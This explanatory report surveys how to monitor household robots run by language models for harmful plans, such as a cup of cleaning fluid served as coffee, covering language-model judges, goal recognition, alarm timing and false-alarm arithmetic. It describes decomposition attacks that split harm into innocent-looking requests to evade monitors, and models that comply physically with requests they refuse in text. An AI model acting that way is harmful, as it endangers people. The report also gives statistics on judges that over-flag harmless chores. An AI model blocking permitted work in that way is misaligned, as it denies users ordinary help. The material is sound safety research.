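Data protection law limits what companies may collect. The European Union's amended AI Act states that this law still applies to personal data that companies handle under the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data, to collect no more than that purpose needs, and to delete the data when the purpose no longer requires them. The chance that the data might one day help detect a harmful plan is a weak reason to keep a year of records about someone's mornings.

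People who object to keeping long records of life at home have a good case, even where the law would allow it. The records cover guests, children and carers who never agreed to be recorded. A thief could use them to learn when the house is empty, and a court or the police could demand them for purposes unrelated to robots. A monitor that counts painkillers holds medical information about whoever takes them. People may also behave differently in their own kitchen if they think a machine is recording them.

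The usual reply is that a little privacy is worth giving up to prevent a poisoning. That would be more persuasive if the poisoning were common or if the monitor needed the whole record to prevent it. Neither is true of the coffee cup, where one stored fact about one object is enough. Several limits cost the monitor little:

- The robot can keep the record in the home and share only the state of an object with other robots there.
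- It can store "cup 7 holds cleaning fluid" and delete the video that established it.
- It can erase names and spoken words within a day or so, unless the monitor has raised an alarm.

Because of these limits, if a guest falls ill a week later, investigators will find that the cup was soiled but not who soiled it. The maker will also have fewer examples from which to improve the monitor, and a monitor with only local records cannot detect a plan spread across several homes. These drawbacks seem acceptable in an ordinary household but are harder to accept in a laboratory, where dangerous materials are routine, staff know their employer records their work, and an accident may need a full investigation.

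### Who could hold the joined record

In a single home, the owner is the natural person to hold the combined log. A small computer there could join the logs of every robot, whoever made them, and the owner could correct a mistake by telling it that the cup has been through the dishwasher. The General Data Protection Regulation also doesn't apply to an owner who keeps the log for purely household purposes. But the owner may be the poisoner and edit the log. Even an unaltered log lets one member of a household watch the others, which is a serious danger where a partner is controlling or violent.

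A robot's maker understands the robot's sensors best and can spot a fault that recurs in many homes, such as a planner that keeps choosing unwashed cups. However, it sees data only from its own brand of robots. A central store of household records would also attract thieves, and the maker might be tempted to use the records for advertising.

The language model's provider may receive commands from robots of several brands, if their planners run on its servers. Brown and colleagues' monitor works from this position, which is the best one for finding plans spread across accounts. However, the provider may not receive the robot's later observations, so it could have the command to wash the cup but no evidence that the robot washed it.

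An authority could combine records from all these companies, and it has legal powers to investigate what it finds. It would also be the most intrusive holder of the records, because a permanent feed from people's kitchens would let the state observe private life in a way it never has before. The Machinery Regulation offers a more limited arrangement, in which the records stay elsewhere and the authority must give reasons before it receives any.

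In the coffee cup example, keeping the records on the owner's computer is enough, as long as the computer protects them from editing and hides each person's requests from the others. A robot maker or model provider that suspects a wider plan could send the computer a narrow query, such as whether any robot in the home has put cleaning fluid into a drinking vessel since Monday, and receive only a yes or no.

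## Using a language model to judge a robot's plan

A complete record does not help if no rule covers the harm. In a demonstration by Altaweel and colleagues, a robot arm on a wheeled base threw away a box containing medicine as one step in a plan for serving coffee. The cup rule does not apply here, and few designers would think to write a rule about medicine in boxes. One catch-all rule is to have a language model, called the judge, decide whether each plan makes sense for a legitimate purpose. The judge gives the verdict directly, unlike the model in *RoboSafe*, which writes tests for a program to run.

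### How well models notice physical dangers

A judge is useful only if it recognises dangers that nobody has pointed out to it. For *CAPSafe*, researchers gave nine models 1,000 pairs of an action and a text description of a room. Half of the actions were safe and half unsafe. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe if the burner is cold. The researchers also had the models plan 243 household tasks in rooms with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards, such as a metal spoon left in the microwave. These are the results for six of the models:

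| Model | Unsafe actions recognised (recall) | Safe actions called unsafe (false-positive rate) | Tasks planned both safely and successfully, with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 16.0% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 11.4% | 29.2% |

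The false-positive rates would probably be lower for everyday commands, because the safe cases all involve actions that are dangerous in other circumstances. Still, the models with the highest recall were also the most likely to reject something harmless.

These models find it much easier to recognise a dangerous action than to keep danger out of a long plan. Qwen3-32B judged single actions most accurately, but only about half of its plans were safe, even with the best prompt and counting safe plans that missed the goal. This is a reason to check plans separately instead of trusting the planner.

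Having a model check its own plan gives mixed results. When prompted to look for hazards and revise their plans, eight of the nine models produced a larger share of safe plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 61% to 72%. But GPT-5-mini's revised plans reached the goal only 61% of the time, down from 80%, so it completed fewer tasks safely.

The rooms in *CAPSafe* come with complete descriptions, whereas a real robot has to find hazards through its cameras. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, gave models camera views of 161 simulated household scenes. GPT-4o met 62% of the applicable safety conditions when the prompt gave only a general reminder to consider hazards, and 91% when the prompt listed those conditions. The model could mostly avoid hazards when told about them, but it identified only 53% of hazards in advance by itself.

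Models also have trouble working out what an action requires and what it changes. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* that OpenAI's o1 refused 96% of openly malicious commands, but only 45% of its plans were safe and complete in scenes with a less obvious danger. Its most common mistake was leaving out a necessary step, such as unwrapping a sandwich before toasting it.

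### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

The models in those tests are older than the ones now in use. Sun and Zhang tested three from the GPT-6 generation, none of which refused a task, and they sorted the dangers by the information needed to recognise them. Let *h* be 1 if the given information is enough to conclude that an instruction is unsafe, and 0 if it is not. *I* is the instruction, *K* is general knowledge and *O* is what the robot's cameras show:

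- *h*(*I*, *K*) = 1 if the instruction is enough, as with a request to draw a hateful symbol.
- *h*(*I*, *K*) = 0 but *h*(*I*, *K*, *O*) = 1 if the robot also has to look, as when a switch powers a soldering iron that is lying on a wooden desk.

The coffee cup example needs another case. If *R* is the trace, then *h*(*I*, *K*, *O*) = 0 but *h*(*I*, *K*, *O*, *R*) = 1, because only the trace shows that the fluid is a cleaning product.

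GPT-6 Astra did badly even when it could see the hazard. Controlling a real robot arm, it rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, although the module was clearly visible in the wrist camera. Across the full set of tasks, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe state rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort, perhaps because the model became better at finishing the tasks it started.

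The same models often recognise the danger when someone asks them about it in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five harmful requests. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18 to 25% when controlling a simulated robot, depending on the control method. One request was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 real-robot runs where models complied, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models did so in text. Models also seldom reconsidered once the robot was moving. Of 214 refusals on safety grounds, only 12 came partway through a task.

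In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm in 15 trials of three harmful tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and refused none of them. As a simple remedy, Grover then gave the same model the instruction and starting camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry the instruction out. The model declined in all 15 cases and accepted all 15 harmless versions.

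With so few trials, the true rate of declining could be as low as 80%. Grover also used recorded images instead of a live robot, and the danger is clear from the words "knife" and "toy basket" alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about the coffee cup. But it is good evidence that a robot should judge whether to act in a separate step, even if the same model does both jobs.

### How PROTEA judges a plan

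Altaweel and colleagues designed PROTEA for plans in which the harmful steps are hard to find among many objects and harmless actions. It starts with a plan and a description of the room:

1. A filter removes the objects that are irrelevant to the plan from the description.
2. The judge receives the next step, the filtered description, the earlier steps and a list of actions the robot can perform.
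3. If the judge classifies the step as malicious, the robot stops, and the planner can try again with extra constraints.
4. If not, a second call to the language model predicts what the step will change and updates the description.
5. The process repeats until the plan ends.

In the coffee-cup plan, the update after the first command records that the cup holds cleaning fluid. Five commands later, the judge receives that fact together with "Serve coffee in the cup on the table".

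This record does the same job as the state machine for the cup rule, but nobody has to define its states in advance. It can also include medicine in a box or a fork in a microwave. But a language model can get an update wrong. PROTEA also predicts the effects of each step instead of observing them, so it has the same weakness as a trace that records only commands.

PROTEA missed harmful plans more often because the judge failed to work out the consequences of facts it had than because of wrong updates. For example, the judge might have a record of a spoon in a bowl but fail to flag the danger when the robot put the bowl in the microwave and switched it on.

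### Testing the judge on HarmPlan

To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset called HarmPlan from 750 ordinary plans in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand, covering fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. Fifty of these are direct and take four to six actions, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 are less obvious and take six to 13 actions, such as pouring soap into a cup and later emptying the cup into a coffee machine. The researchers inserted these behaviours into ordinary plans and ran the results in the simulator to make sure that they worked:

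| Difficulty | Harmful behaviour | Position in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Direct | All together, at the start or the end |
| Medium | Less obvious | Separated by two to four harmless steps |
| Hard | Less obvious | Separated by five or more harmless steps |

The easy plans differ from the others in both the subtlety of the behaviour and the gaps, so a judge may do worse on medium plans because the behaviour is subtler and not because of the gaps. Comparing medium plans with hard ones is a fairer test of the effect of distance.

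Six models acted as judge. As a baseline, each read the whole plan once, with a description of everything in the room. The table compares this with PROTEA for the three models whose PROTEA scores the researchers published as numbers:

| Model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
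| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.924 | 0.787 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.914 | 0.532 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.903 | 0.507 | – | – |

Reading the whole plan at once worked surprisingly well. At least 90% of each model's alarms were correct, and the best model missed fewer than one in 20 harmful plans, though Phi-4 missed about half. The three models at the bottom of the table did worst when the harmful steps were far apart. PROTEA helped them considerably, even on hard plans. Just removing irrelevant objects, with the plan still read all at once, raised their recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans.

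For the other three models, PROTEA left recall almost unchanged and produced many more false alarms. Grok-3-mini's false alarms rose from about eight to 45 for every 100 correct alarms, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from four to 33.

The judges raised false alarms when the robot approached a rubbish bin, before it had thrown anything away. They also did so when it switched on a second light, which was unnecessary but harmless, and when it discarded clean towels, which was wasteful. The whole plan shows that the robot went to the bin to throw away some packaging, but PROTEA's judge receives only the steps so far and has to predict what comes next.

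Judging each step also creates more opportunities for error than giving one verdict on the whole plan. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will stop 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of harmless plans with 20 steps.

Altaweel and colleagues suggest that the three affected models overreact because of their safety training and the lengthy reasoning they do before answering. This is plausible, but the researchers could not inspect how the companies had trained the models. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may overreact less, but *CAPSafe* gives some reason to doubt this, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-mini still rejected many safe actions.

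The scores would be hard to reproduce in a real home for reasons other than the age of the models. The simulator supplies a correct description of every object. Each harmful plan also began as a sensible plan for one activity, so the inserted steps may stand out. But a home robot might wipe the sink, water the plants and take out the rubbish in one afternoon, and no single activity connects these commands. The attacks are also fixed, because nobody revised a plan after the judge rejected it.

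Harmful plans are also much rarer in homes than in HarmPlan. If half of the test plans were harmful, GPT-OSS-120B's false-positive rate would be about 3% when it read whole plans and 28% with PROTEA. In a home where 1% of plans were harmful, its precision would fall to about 21% and 3%, respectively.

### Whole plans or single steps

Altaweel and colleagues recommend either whole-plan reading or PROTEA for the stronger models. But whole-plan reading looks better for those models in their results, since it gives far fewer false alarms than PROTEA with practically the same recall and needs only one model call.

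But the coffee-cup commands arrive separately over an afternoon, so the judge has no whole plan to read when the user asks for the cleaning fluid. A possible compromise is to keep PROTEA's updated record but have the judge decide, at each new command, whether the commands in the trace so far add up to harm, instead of whether the latest one looks suspicious. Altaweel and colleagues did not test this version.

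*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes RuleGraph, a system that splits a long instruction into parts and judges each part in the context of the whole instruction. It then checks for parts that are acceptable alone but harmful together, and removes the fewest parts needed to break up the harmful combination. The robot carries out the rest. If someone gave all six coffee-cup commands as one instruction, a robot using RuleGraph could leave out the coffee and still water the plants.

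One test compared RuleGraph with a single judge that read the whole plan and sent it back for revision if necessary. Both systems used GPT-4o. The test included 97 long instructions, most of which mixed ordinary tasks with one attack. The single judge let 14% of the attacks through and handled only 19% of the instructions correctly, often because it refused the harmless parts too. RuleGraph blocked every attack and handled 84% of the instructions correctly. It also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set, although 40 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

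Some of this improvement comes from RuleGraph repeatedly checking its plans against safety rules, rather than from better judging. Each harmful combination was also inside a single instruction, so to detect the harm in the coffee cup example, the system would have to treat the afternoon's trace as one long instruction.

### How much of the room to describe

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, PROTEA's filter reduced the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) needed to check a plan from about 123,000 to about 18,000. It also reduced the time from 52 seconds to 25.

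The filter could also remove the object that makes the plan dangerous. A plan might not mention the curtain beside a candle the robot will light, or the child on the floor when the robot carries a hot pan. A safer filter would keep the objects the robot will handle, people, anything near the robot's path, and any object with a warning in its history. The description should include the cup of cleaner even when the user just asks for coffee, because the planner might pick that cup.

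Giving the judge a camera image as well doesn't necessarily help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, found that text-only judges became worse at stopping attacks when they also received the robot's view. The form of the information seems to matter more than the amount. When Lu and colleagues marked the position of each movable object in the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 66% of hazards, up from 48%. Captions the models wrote for themselves didn't help, probably because they left out the spatial details that make a scene dangerous.

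This favours giving the model a structured list of objects, with their contents and positions, over a photograph or a general description. The trace already contains most of the information for this list.

### Asking about purpose or about effects

A language model can judge a plan by whether it has a legitimate purpose or by whether its effects are harmful, and these tests catch different plans. RuleGraph uses both. Its prompt tells the model to accept a part of an instruction if that part has "a realistic ordinary purpose" that doesn't depend on harming or deceiving anyone. A separate check later evaluates the state of the world that the remaining parts would produce.

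A language model asked about a plan's effects easily catches the case of the forgetful householder, because someone would drink cleaning fluid. If asked about the plan's purpose, it misses the case, as the general purpose criterion would.

A plan's physical effects are less informative when the harm depends on what the owner wants. Throwing away a phone has the same physical effect whether it is broken or someone needs it tomorrow. This may be why all six of PROTEA's judges had their lowest recall on plans that lost important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. For these plans, the judge needs to check the user's requests for a reason for the action, and the robot may have to ask the user.

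The designer also has to decide what the robot should do when the user gives no reason for a command. RuleGraph allows its judge to reject only on positive evidence of harm, not because the user left out a detail. It would probably let the robot put the cup of cleaner on the dining table, whereas the purpose rule for poisonous containers would make the robot ask why. RuleGraph's approach interrupts people less but relies more on the later check of effects.

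The judge should not rely on the planner's explanation. RuleGraph's planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but Taheri and colleagues withhold that explanation from the judge so that a persuasive argument cannot make up for an unsafe plan. The supergun's buyers, for example, had a persuasive argument for their tubes. The judge does need the user's own words to tell whether a step serves the request, but it should treat them as a claim to compare with the trace.

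### What a judge costs to run

PROTEA makes about two calls to a language model for each step, one for the verdict and one for the update. In a trial on 18 plans of about 11 steps each, checking a plan cost $0.003 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0054 with Grok-3-mini. At those rates, checking 300 steps a day would cost a household 8 to 14 cents, or somewhat more if the judge also had to read a growing history.

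Time is the greater difficulty. Checking the average plan took 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini (just over two seconds a step) and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini (about 18 seconds a step). A robot can avoid a two-second wait by checking the next step while it carries out the current one. An 18-second delay before each step would make the robot almost useless for chores. RuleGraph can need many more model calls, because it makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, revises each plan up to six times and then merges them. Grover's check adds only one call before the robot moves, but it would not catch a danger that appears later.

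A maker could save most of the judging time by running the judge only after certain changes in the record, such as a valuable object going into a bin. Watering the plants would then need no verdict. But someone has to list those changes in advance, and the judge would never examine a harmful plan that involved none of them.

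## How early a harmful plan can be recognised

A warning about a harmful plan is useful only if it comes while someone can still stop the robot. In the coffee-cup plan, each of the first five commands could be part of an ordinary afternoon's work, and the sixth leaves perhaps a minute before someone drinks. An office can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can undo a poisoning. Waiting for certainty may therefore mean acting too late, while acting on the first hint will interrupt many people who are only cleaning the kitchen.

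### Inferring a goal from the steps so far

Researchers use the term goal recognition for working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they have done so far. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe it as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and finds the steps, while goal recognition starts with some of the steps and looks for the goal. Their method needs a list of possible goals and a probability for each before anyone has acted. It then updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

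P(*G* | *O*) = *α* × P(*O* | *G*) × P(*G*)

Here *G* is a goal, *O* is the observed steps, and *α* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The more likely the observed steps are given a goal, the more that goal's probability rises.

With one harmful goal and one harmless one, the rule becomes a multiplication. At each step, the monitor multiplies the odds of harm by the number of times likelier that step is under the harmful goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a poisoning on any given afternoon are 1 to 100,000:

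| Command | Times likelier if the goal is poisoning | Odds of poisoning afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Pour some cleaning fluid into the cup | 100 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Wipe the sink | 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Put the cup on the table | 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Water the plants | 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Take out the rubbish | 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
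| Serve coffee in the cup on the table | 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The figure of 100 for the pouring would be right if every poisoner gave this command but only one in 100 harmless households did so on a given afternoon. Each later figure takes the earlier steps into account, so the last one compares only households that already have a cup of cleaner on the table.

The chores are equally likely under both goals, so they leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Two steps that are more likely under the harmful goal raise the probability of poisoning about 9,000-fold, but only to 9%, because poisoning was so unlikely to begin with. Poisoning becomes the more likely explanation only when someone asks the robot for coffee, and by then the robot is about to carry out the poisoning.

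In practice nobody has counted how often poisoners put cups on tables. Ramírez and Geffner estimate such figures from the cost of plans, on the assumption that people prefer cheap plans to expensive ones. For each goal, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

P(*O* | *G*) ÷ P(not *O* | *G*) = e^(−*β*Δ)

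where *β* is a positive number that sets how strongly people prefer cheap plans. Suppose that cleaning the sink takes four steps, or six if the cup of cleaner also goes to the dining table. Then Δ is 2, and with *β* = 1 the probability of the trip to the table is about 12%. If poisoning a guest at that table takes five steps with the trip and seven without it, Δ is −2 and the probability is about 88%. The trip is therefore about seven times likelier under the poisoning goal.

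How early a harmful plan can be recognised depends on which harmless goals are on the list. If the user wants to polish the table, the cleaner has to go there anyway, so the trip is no longer evidence of poisoning. The method also assumes that the effect of each action is certain and that the observer knows the full starting state, which is rarely true in a home.

One of the paper's examples shows how early steps can mislead a monitor that settles on an answer too soon. Someone crosses a grid by an indirect route towards one of six places, labelled A to F. For the first three steps, A, B and C are the most likely destinations. After the seventh step, C and D are the most likely. The true destination, E, stands out only after the eleventh.

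The researchers also tested the method in a kitchen where someone was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. With an optimal planner and only 10% of the plan's actions, the program ranked the true meal as the most likely goal, alone or tied, in 88% of cases. With at least half of the actions, it did so every time, but other meals sometimes tied with the true one even when the program had every observable action.

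These tests probably make recognition look easier than it would be for a robot monitor. The program received actions from throughout the plan, including late and revealing ones, whereas a live monitor has only the beginning. All the goals were also equally likely at the start, so identifying the right one took much less evidence than identifying a harmful plan when the initial odds against it are 100,000 to 1.

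### Changing the kitchen instead of the monitor

If a harmful plan and a harmless one begin with the same steps, better inference cannot tell them apart until the steps differ. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this limit with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take while those steps still fit the best plans for at least two different goals. A high number means that even a perfect observer may need to see many steps before recognising the goal.

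The researchers' example is an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before turning towards either, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier just inside the entrance forces passengers to turn at once and reduces the distinctiveness to 0. Nobody has to walk further, which the researchers require of every change.

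The researchers removed some of the available actions in four types of planning problem to look for improvements of this kind. Their faster search found an improvement in 9 to 47% of the problems, depending on the type, and shortened the unrevealed stretch by an average of 1 to 3.5 steps. It ran out of time on some problems, so the true share may be higher. Still, in many environments a designer would probably have to accept some inconvenience for earlier recognition.

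The single barrier also works only if passengers take the shortest route. In Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, passengers may take up to two extra steps, through carelessness or to hide where they are going. The worst-case distinctiveness of the open hall then rises to 6, and one barrier no longer helps, although three bring it to 0. Gaps in sensor coverage have a similar effect. If no sensor covers a passenger's first step to one side, that step reveals nothing until someone adds one.

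In the coffee-cup plan, the purpose can stay hidden for five commands, because someone who wanted a clean kitchen and a polished table might give all five. The household could make the plan easier to recognise by keeping a marked measuring jug beside the cleaner and permitting the robot to pour cleaner only into that jug. A request to pour cleaner into a drinking cup would then stand out at the first command, and ordinary cleaning would take no more steps than before. The request would not prove harmful intent, since the jug might be in the dishwasher, and the restriction would not help when people pour the cleaner themselves.

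A home that reveals everyone's goals early reduces their privacy. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) also covers how designers can plan for keeping goals private. The jug is a good compromise because it distinguishes cleaning from poisoning and reveals almost nothing else about the household.

### When monitors of software agents raise the alarm

Most evidence about when alarms are raised comes from software agents, and the early results seemed encouraging. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking requests. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The paper's defence, which it calls "surprisingly easy", used a small language model to judge all the requests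 so far each time a new one arrived. This monitor stopped 93% of the attacks and outperformed models including the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half.

Pramod and colleagues point out that DecomposedHarm's scoring credits any flag at or before the request that makes the harm achievable. A monitor that objected to the first innocent request in an attack would get full credit, so the score doesn't measure whether a monitor stops attacks at a sensible moment.

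Their own benchmark, from the University of Oxford, scores timing with a harm window, the stretch of a trace from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the harm. In one trace of 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user leads an agent through stealing a company's financial data:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email designed to steal passwords | Too early |
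| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | In the window, which opens here |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to sending the financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Makes the call that sends the data | In the window, which closes here |
| 71 | Reports that the work is complete | Too late |

When the researchers allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless traces, most monitors caught 78 to 96% of the harmful decompositions. They placed the first flag inside the window in only 14 to 50%. Even these figures are generous, because the researchers picked each monitor's best threshold using the traces on which they then scored it. With thresholds fixed in advance, four monitors based on the language model Gemma 4 divided the harmful traces as follows:

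| What the monitor judges | First flag too early | First flag in the window | First flag too late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| The intent of all the tasks, using the whole conversation | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| The agent's latest action, using the whole conversation | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Quotations that a separate model call selects from the conversation | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

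Late flags are rare, so almost all of the shortfall comes from flags before the window opens. More context made the monitors better at catching harm but also made them flag earlier. Part of the difference comes from how flags are counted, because the window opens only with the agent's message, and the monitor that judges intent often flags the user's request one message earlier. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages and chose the most favourable threshold, that monitor's share in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

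Many of the other early flags were also reasonable. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the benchmark's label was late, and only one had no good reason. A company would probably want a warning while the email was still a draft.

The researchers also made copies of the harmful traces in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so nothing harmful happens. With most of the language models they tried, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies before the refusal. The start of the window is also uncertain, because a language model labelled it. A model from another company independently labelled 40 of the traces and marked exactly the same message in 27.

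Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *PASTABench*, whose scenarios are partly about physical work. They built 1,139 step-by-step stories from collections about cooking, laboratory safety and software tools, and a language model acted them out. In each story, the researchers marked the earliest sign of danger and the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor had to interrupt between these two points and name the right type of risk.

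The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time in 40.74% of the stories. On average, the models interrupted before any sign of danger in 46.6% of stories and too late in only 0.44%. PROTEA's step-by-step judge also reacted too early, raising alarms when the robot merely approached a rubbish bin. The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer ones may time their interruptions better. Every story contains a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work.

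Some models seemed to react to alarming words rather than to what was happening. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "knife", "steam" and "transfer" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted at the right time instead of too early in 115 stories. The open model QwQ-32B made the same improvement in only 27, although it had originally interrupted too early almost as often as Gemini. Smaller models also failed to recognise an overheating steriliser when the only signs were rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal.

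A monitor that works this way would react to "cleaning fluid" in the first coffee-cup command, when the robot may only be helping with the housework, but would not react to the last command.

### What carries over to robots

A monitor usually has more time to act with a robot than with a software agent. A typical harm window in the Oxford decompositions is ten messages long, and software can exchange ten messages in seconds. A robot takes longer because it has to make the coffee, carry it and put it down. Even PROTEA's slower judge would probably finish in time to stop the robot before it reached the table with the drink.

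Some decisive steps, however, take almost no time. A glass dropped from one metre hits the floor in less than half a second, and a liquid cannot go back into its bottle once it has mixed with another. A slow judge therefore has to finish before the gripper opens or the bottle tips. Designers can list the irreversible actions and require a verdict before each one.

Early flags are also harder to justify in a home. In the Oxford traces, preparation often reveals the harmful plan, because people rarely have an innocent reason to draft an email that steals passwords. Preparing the poisoning only involves pouring a cleaner and moving a cup, so stopping the robot at that stage would mostly interrupt harmless chores. Pramod and colleagues found that early flags are often justified, because most of those they examined fell on real attacks, but that finding does not carry over to ordinary chores.

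Like any test of purpose, goal recognition also misses harm caused by the forgetful householder. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a system that predicts a plan's outcome instead of the user's goal. It learns a model of an agent's behaviour and uses it to estimate the probability that the agent will break a safety rule, before the agent commits to an action. The system still needs a rule that covers the harm, and if the model is learned from everyday use, its training data may contain few examples of the rare sequence that causes the harm.

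### Waiting for evidence or stopping at the first sign

The odds in the coffee-cup example also show what each choice would cost harmless households:

| When the robot stops | Harmless households interrupted for each poisoning |
|---|---|
| At the first command, when the user asks for cleaner in the cup | 1,000 |
| At the third, when the user asks for the cup on the table | 10 |
| At the sixth, when the user asks for coffee in that cup | 0.1 |

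Waiting until the last command to raise an alarm, as the cup rule does, instead of raising it at the first removes 99.99% of the false alarms. If the robot is the only one that can serve the coffee, waiting does not reduce safety, because refusing the last command prevents the poisoning just as well as refusing the first.

The argument for stopping earlier is that the robot may not get another chance. Once the cup is on the table, a guest could mistake the clear fluid for water and drink it, or a householder could pour the coffee by hand, so the robot putting the cup down may be the last event the monitor can prevent. At that point the probability of a deliberate poisoning is only 9%, but the possible harm is severe and leaving the cup beside the sink causes little inconvenience. Weaker evidence can justify a mild response, such as a question or a short delay.

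*ProbGuard* used about 12% fewer tokens than a system that checks after each action, because it rejected unsafe plans before the agent had worked through them. But its tests on a household agent show that settings that prevent more violations can leave more tasks unfinished.

For each kind of harm, a designer can look for the last step that the robot controls and can still safely refuse. The monitor can keep collecting evidence until that step, but then it has to decide with the evidence it has, even if a later event would have shown whether the plan was harmful.

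Waiting for more evidence does not help when the step that reveals the plan is also the one that cannot be undone. Two products that are dangerous together may each be on the counter for an ordinary reason, and the robot may get no further clue until it pours one into the other. By then, recognising the user's goal would be too late. A rule against mixing the products, or storing them separately, would prevent the harm without the monitor having to guess anyone's intent.

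## False alarms and how to respond to an alert

Because harmful plans are rare in homes, even an accurate monitor will mostly interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks *N* plans. Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then *Np* plans are harmful, and the monitor flags *rNp* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are harmless, and it flags *fN*(1 − *p*) of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

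precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A hypothetical company's robots carry out a million plans a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2.7%. Both rates are close to what Brown and colleagues measured for software agents, but the base rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented.

| | Harmful plans flagged, out of 10 | Harmless plans flagged | Precision |
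|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 8.5 | About 27,000 | 0.03% |
| First check, then a second | 7.65 | 270 | 2.8% |

With the first check alone, only about one alarm in 3,200 is real. Catching all ten harmful plans would hardly improve this ratio, because the monitor would still raise 27,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00085%, or one false alarm per 118,000 harmless plans.

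Even showing that a monitor was this accurate would be hard. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.00085%, a tester would need to run it on about 353,000 harmless plans with no false alarms. The tests of robot judges described so far used far fewer plans.

The second check in the table examines only the plans that the first one flagged. It has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Assuming its errors are independent of the first check's, it removes 99% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses less than one harmful plan a day. Since it examines fewer than 3% of all plans, it can be slower and more expensive than the first.

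This calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently, but two language models that read the same trace may make the same mistake, such as taking a bottle of vinegar for a poison. If one in ten of the first check's false alarms had a cause that always triggered a false alarm in the second check too, about 2,940 false alarms would remain instead of 270. A second check therefore helps most if it uses different evidence, such as a fresh camera image or the weight of the bottle.

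### Small errors over many steps

False alarms also accumulate within a plan if the monitor judges every step. If the false-positive rate is 0.5% per step and errors are independent, a harmless 30-step plan has a 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%, chance of at least one false alarm. A household whose robot takes 300 steps a day would have about a 78% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

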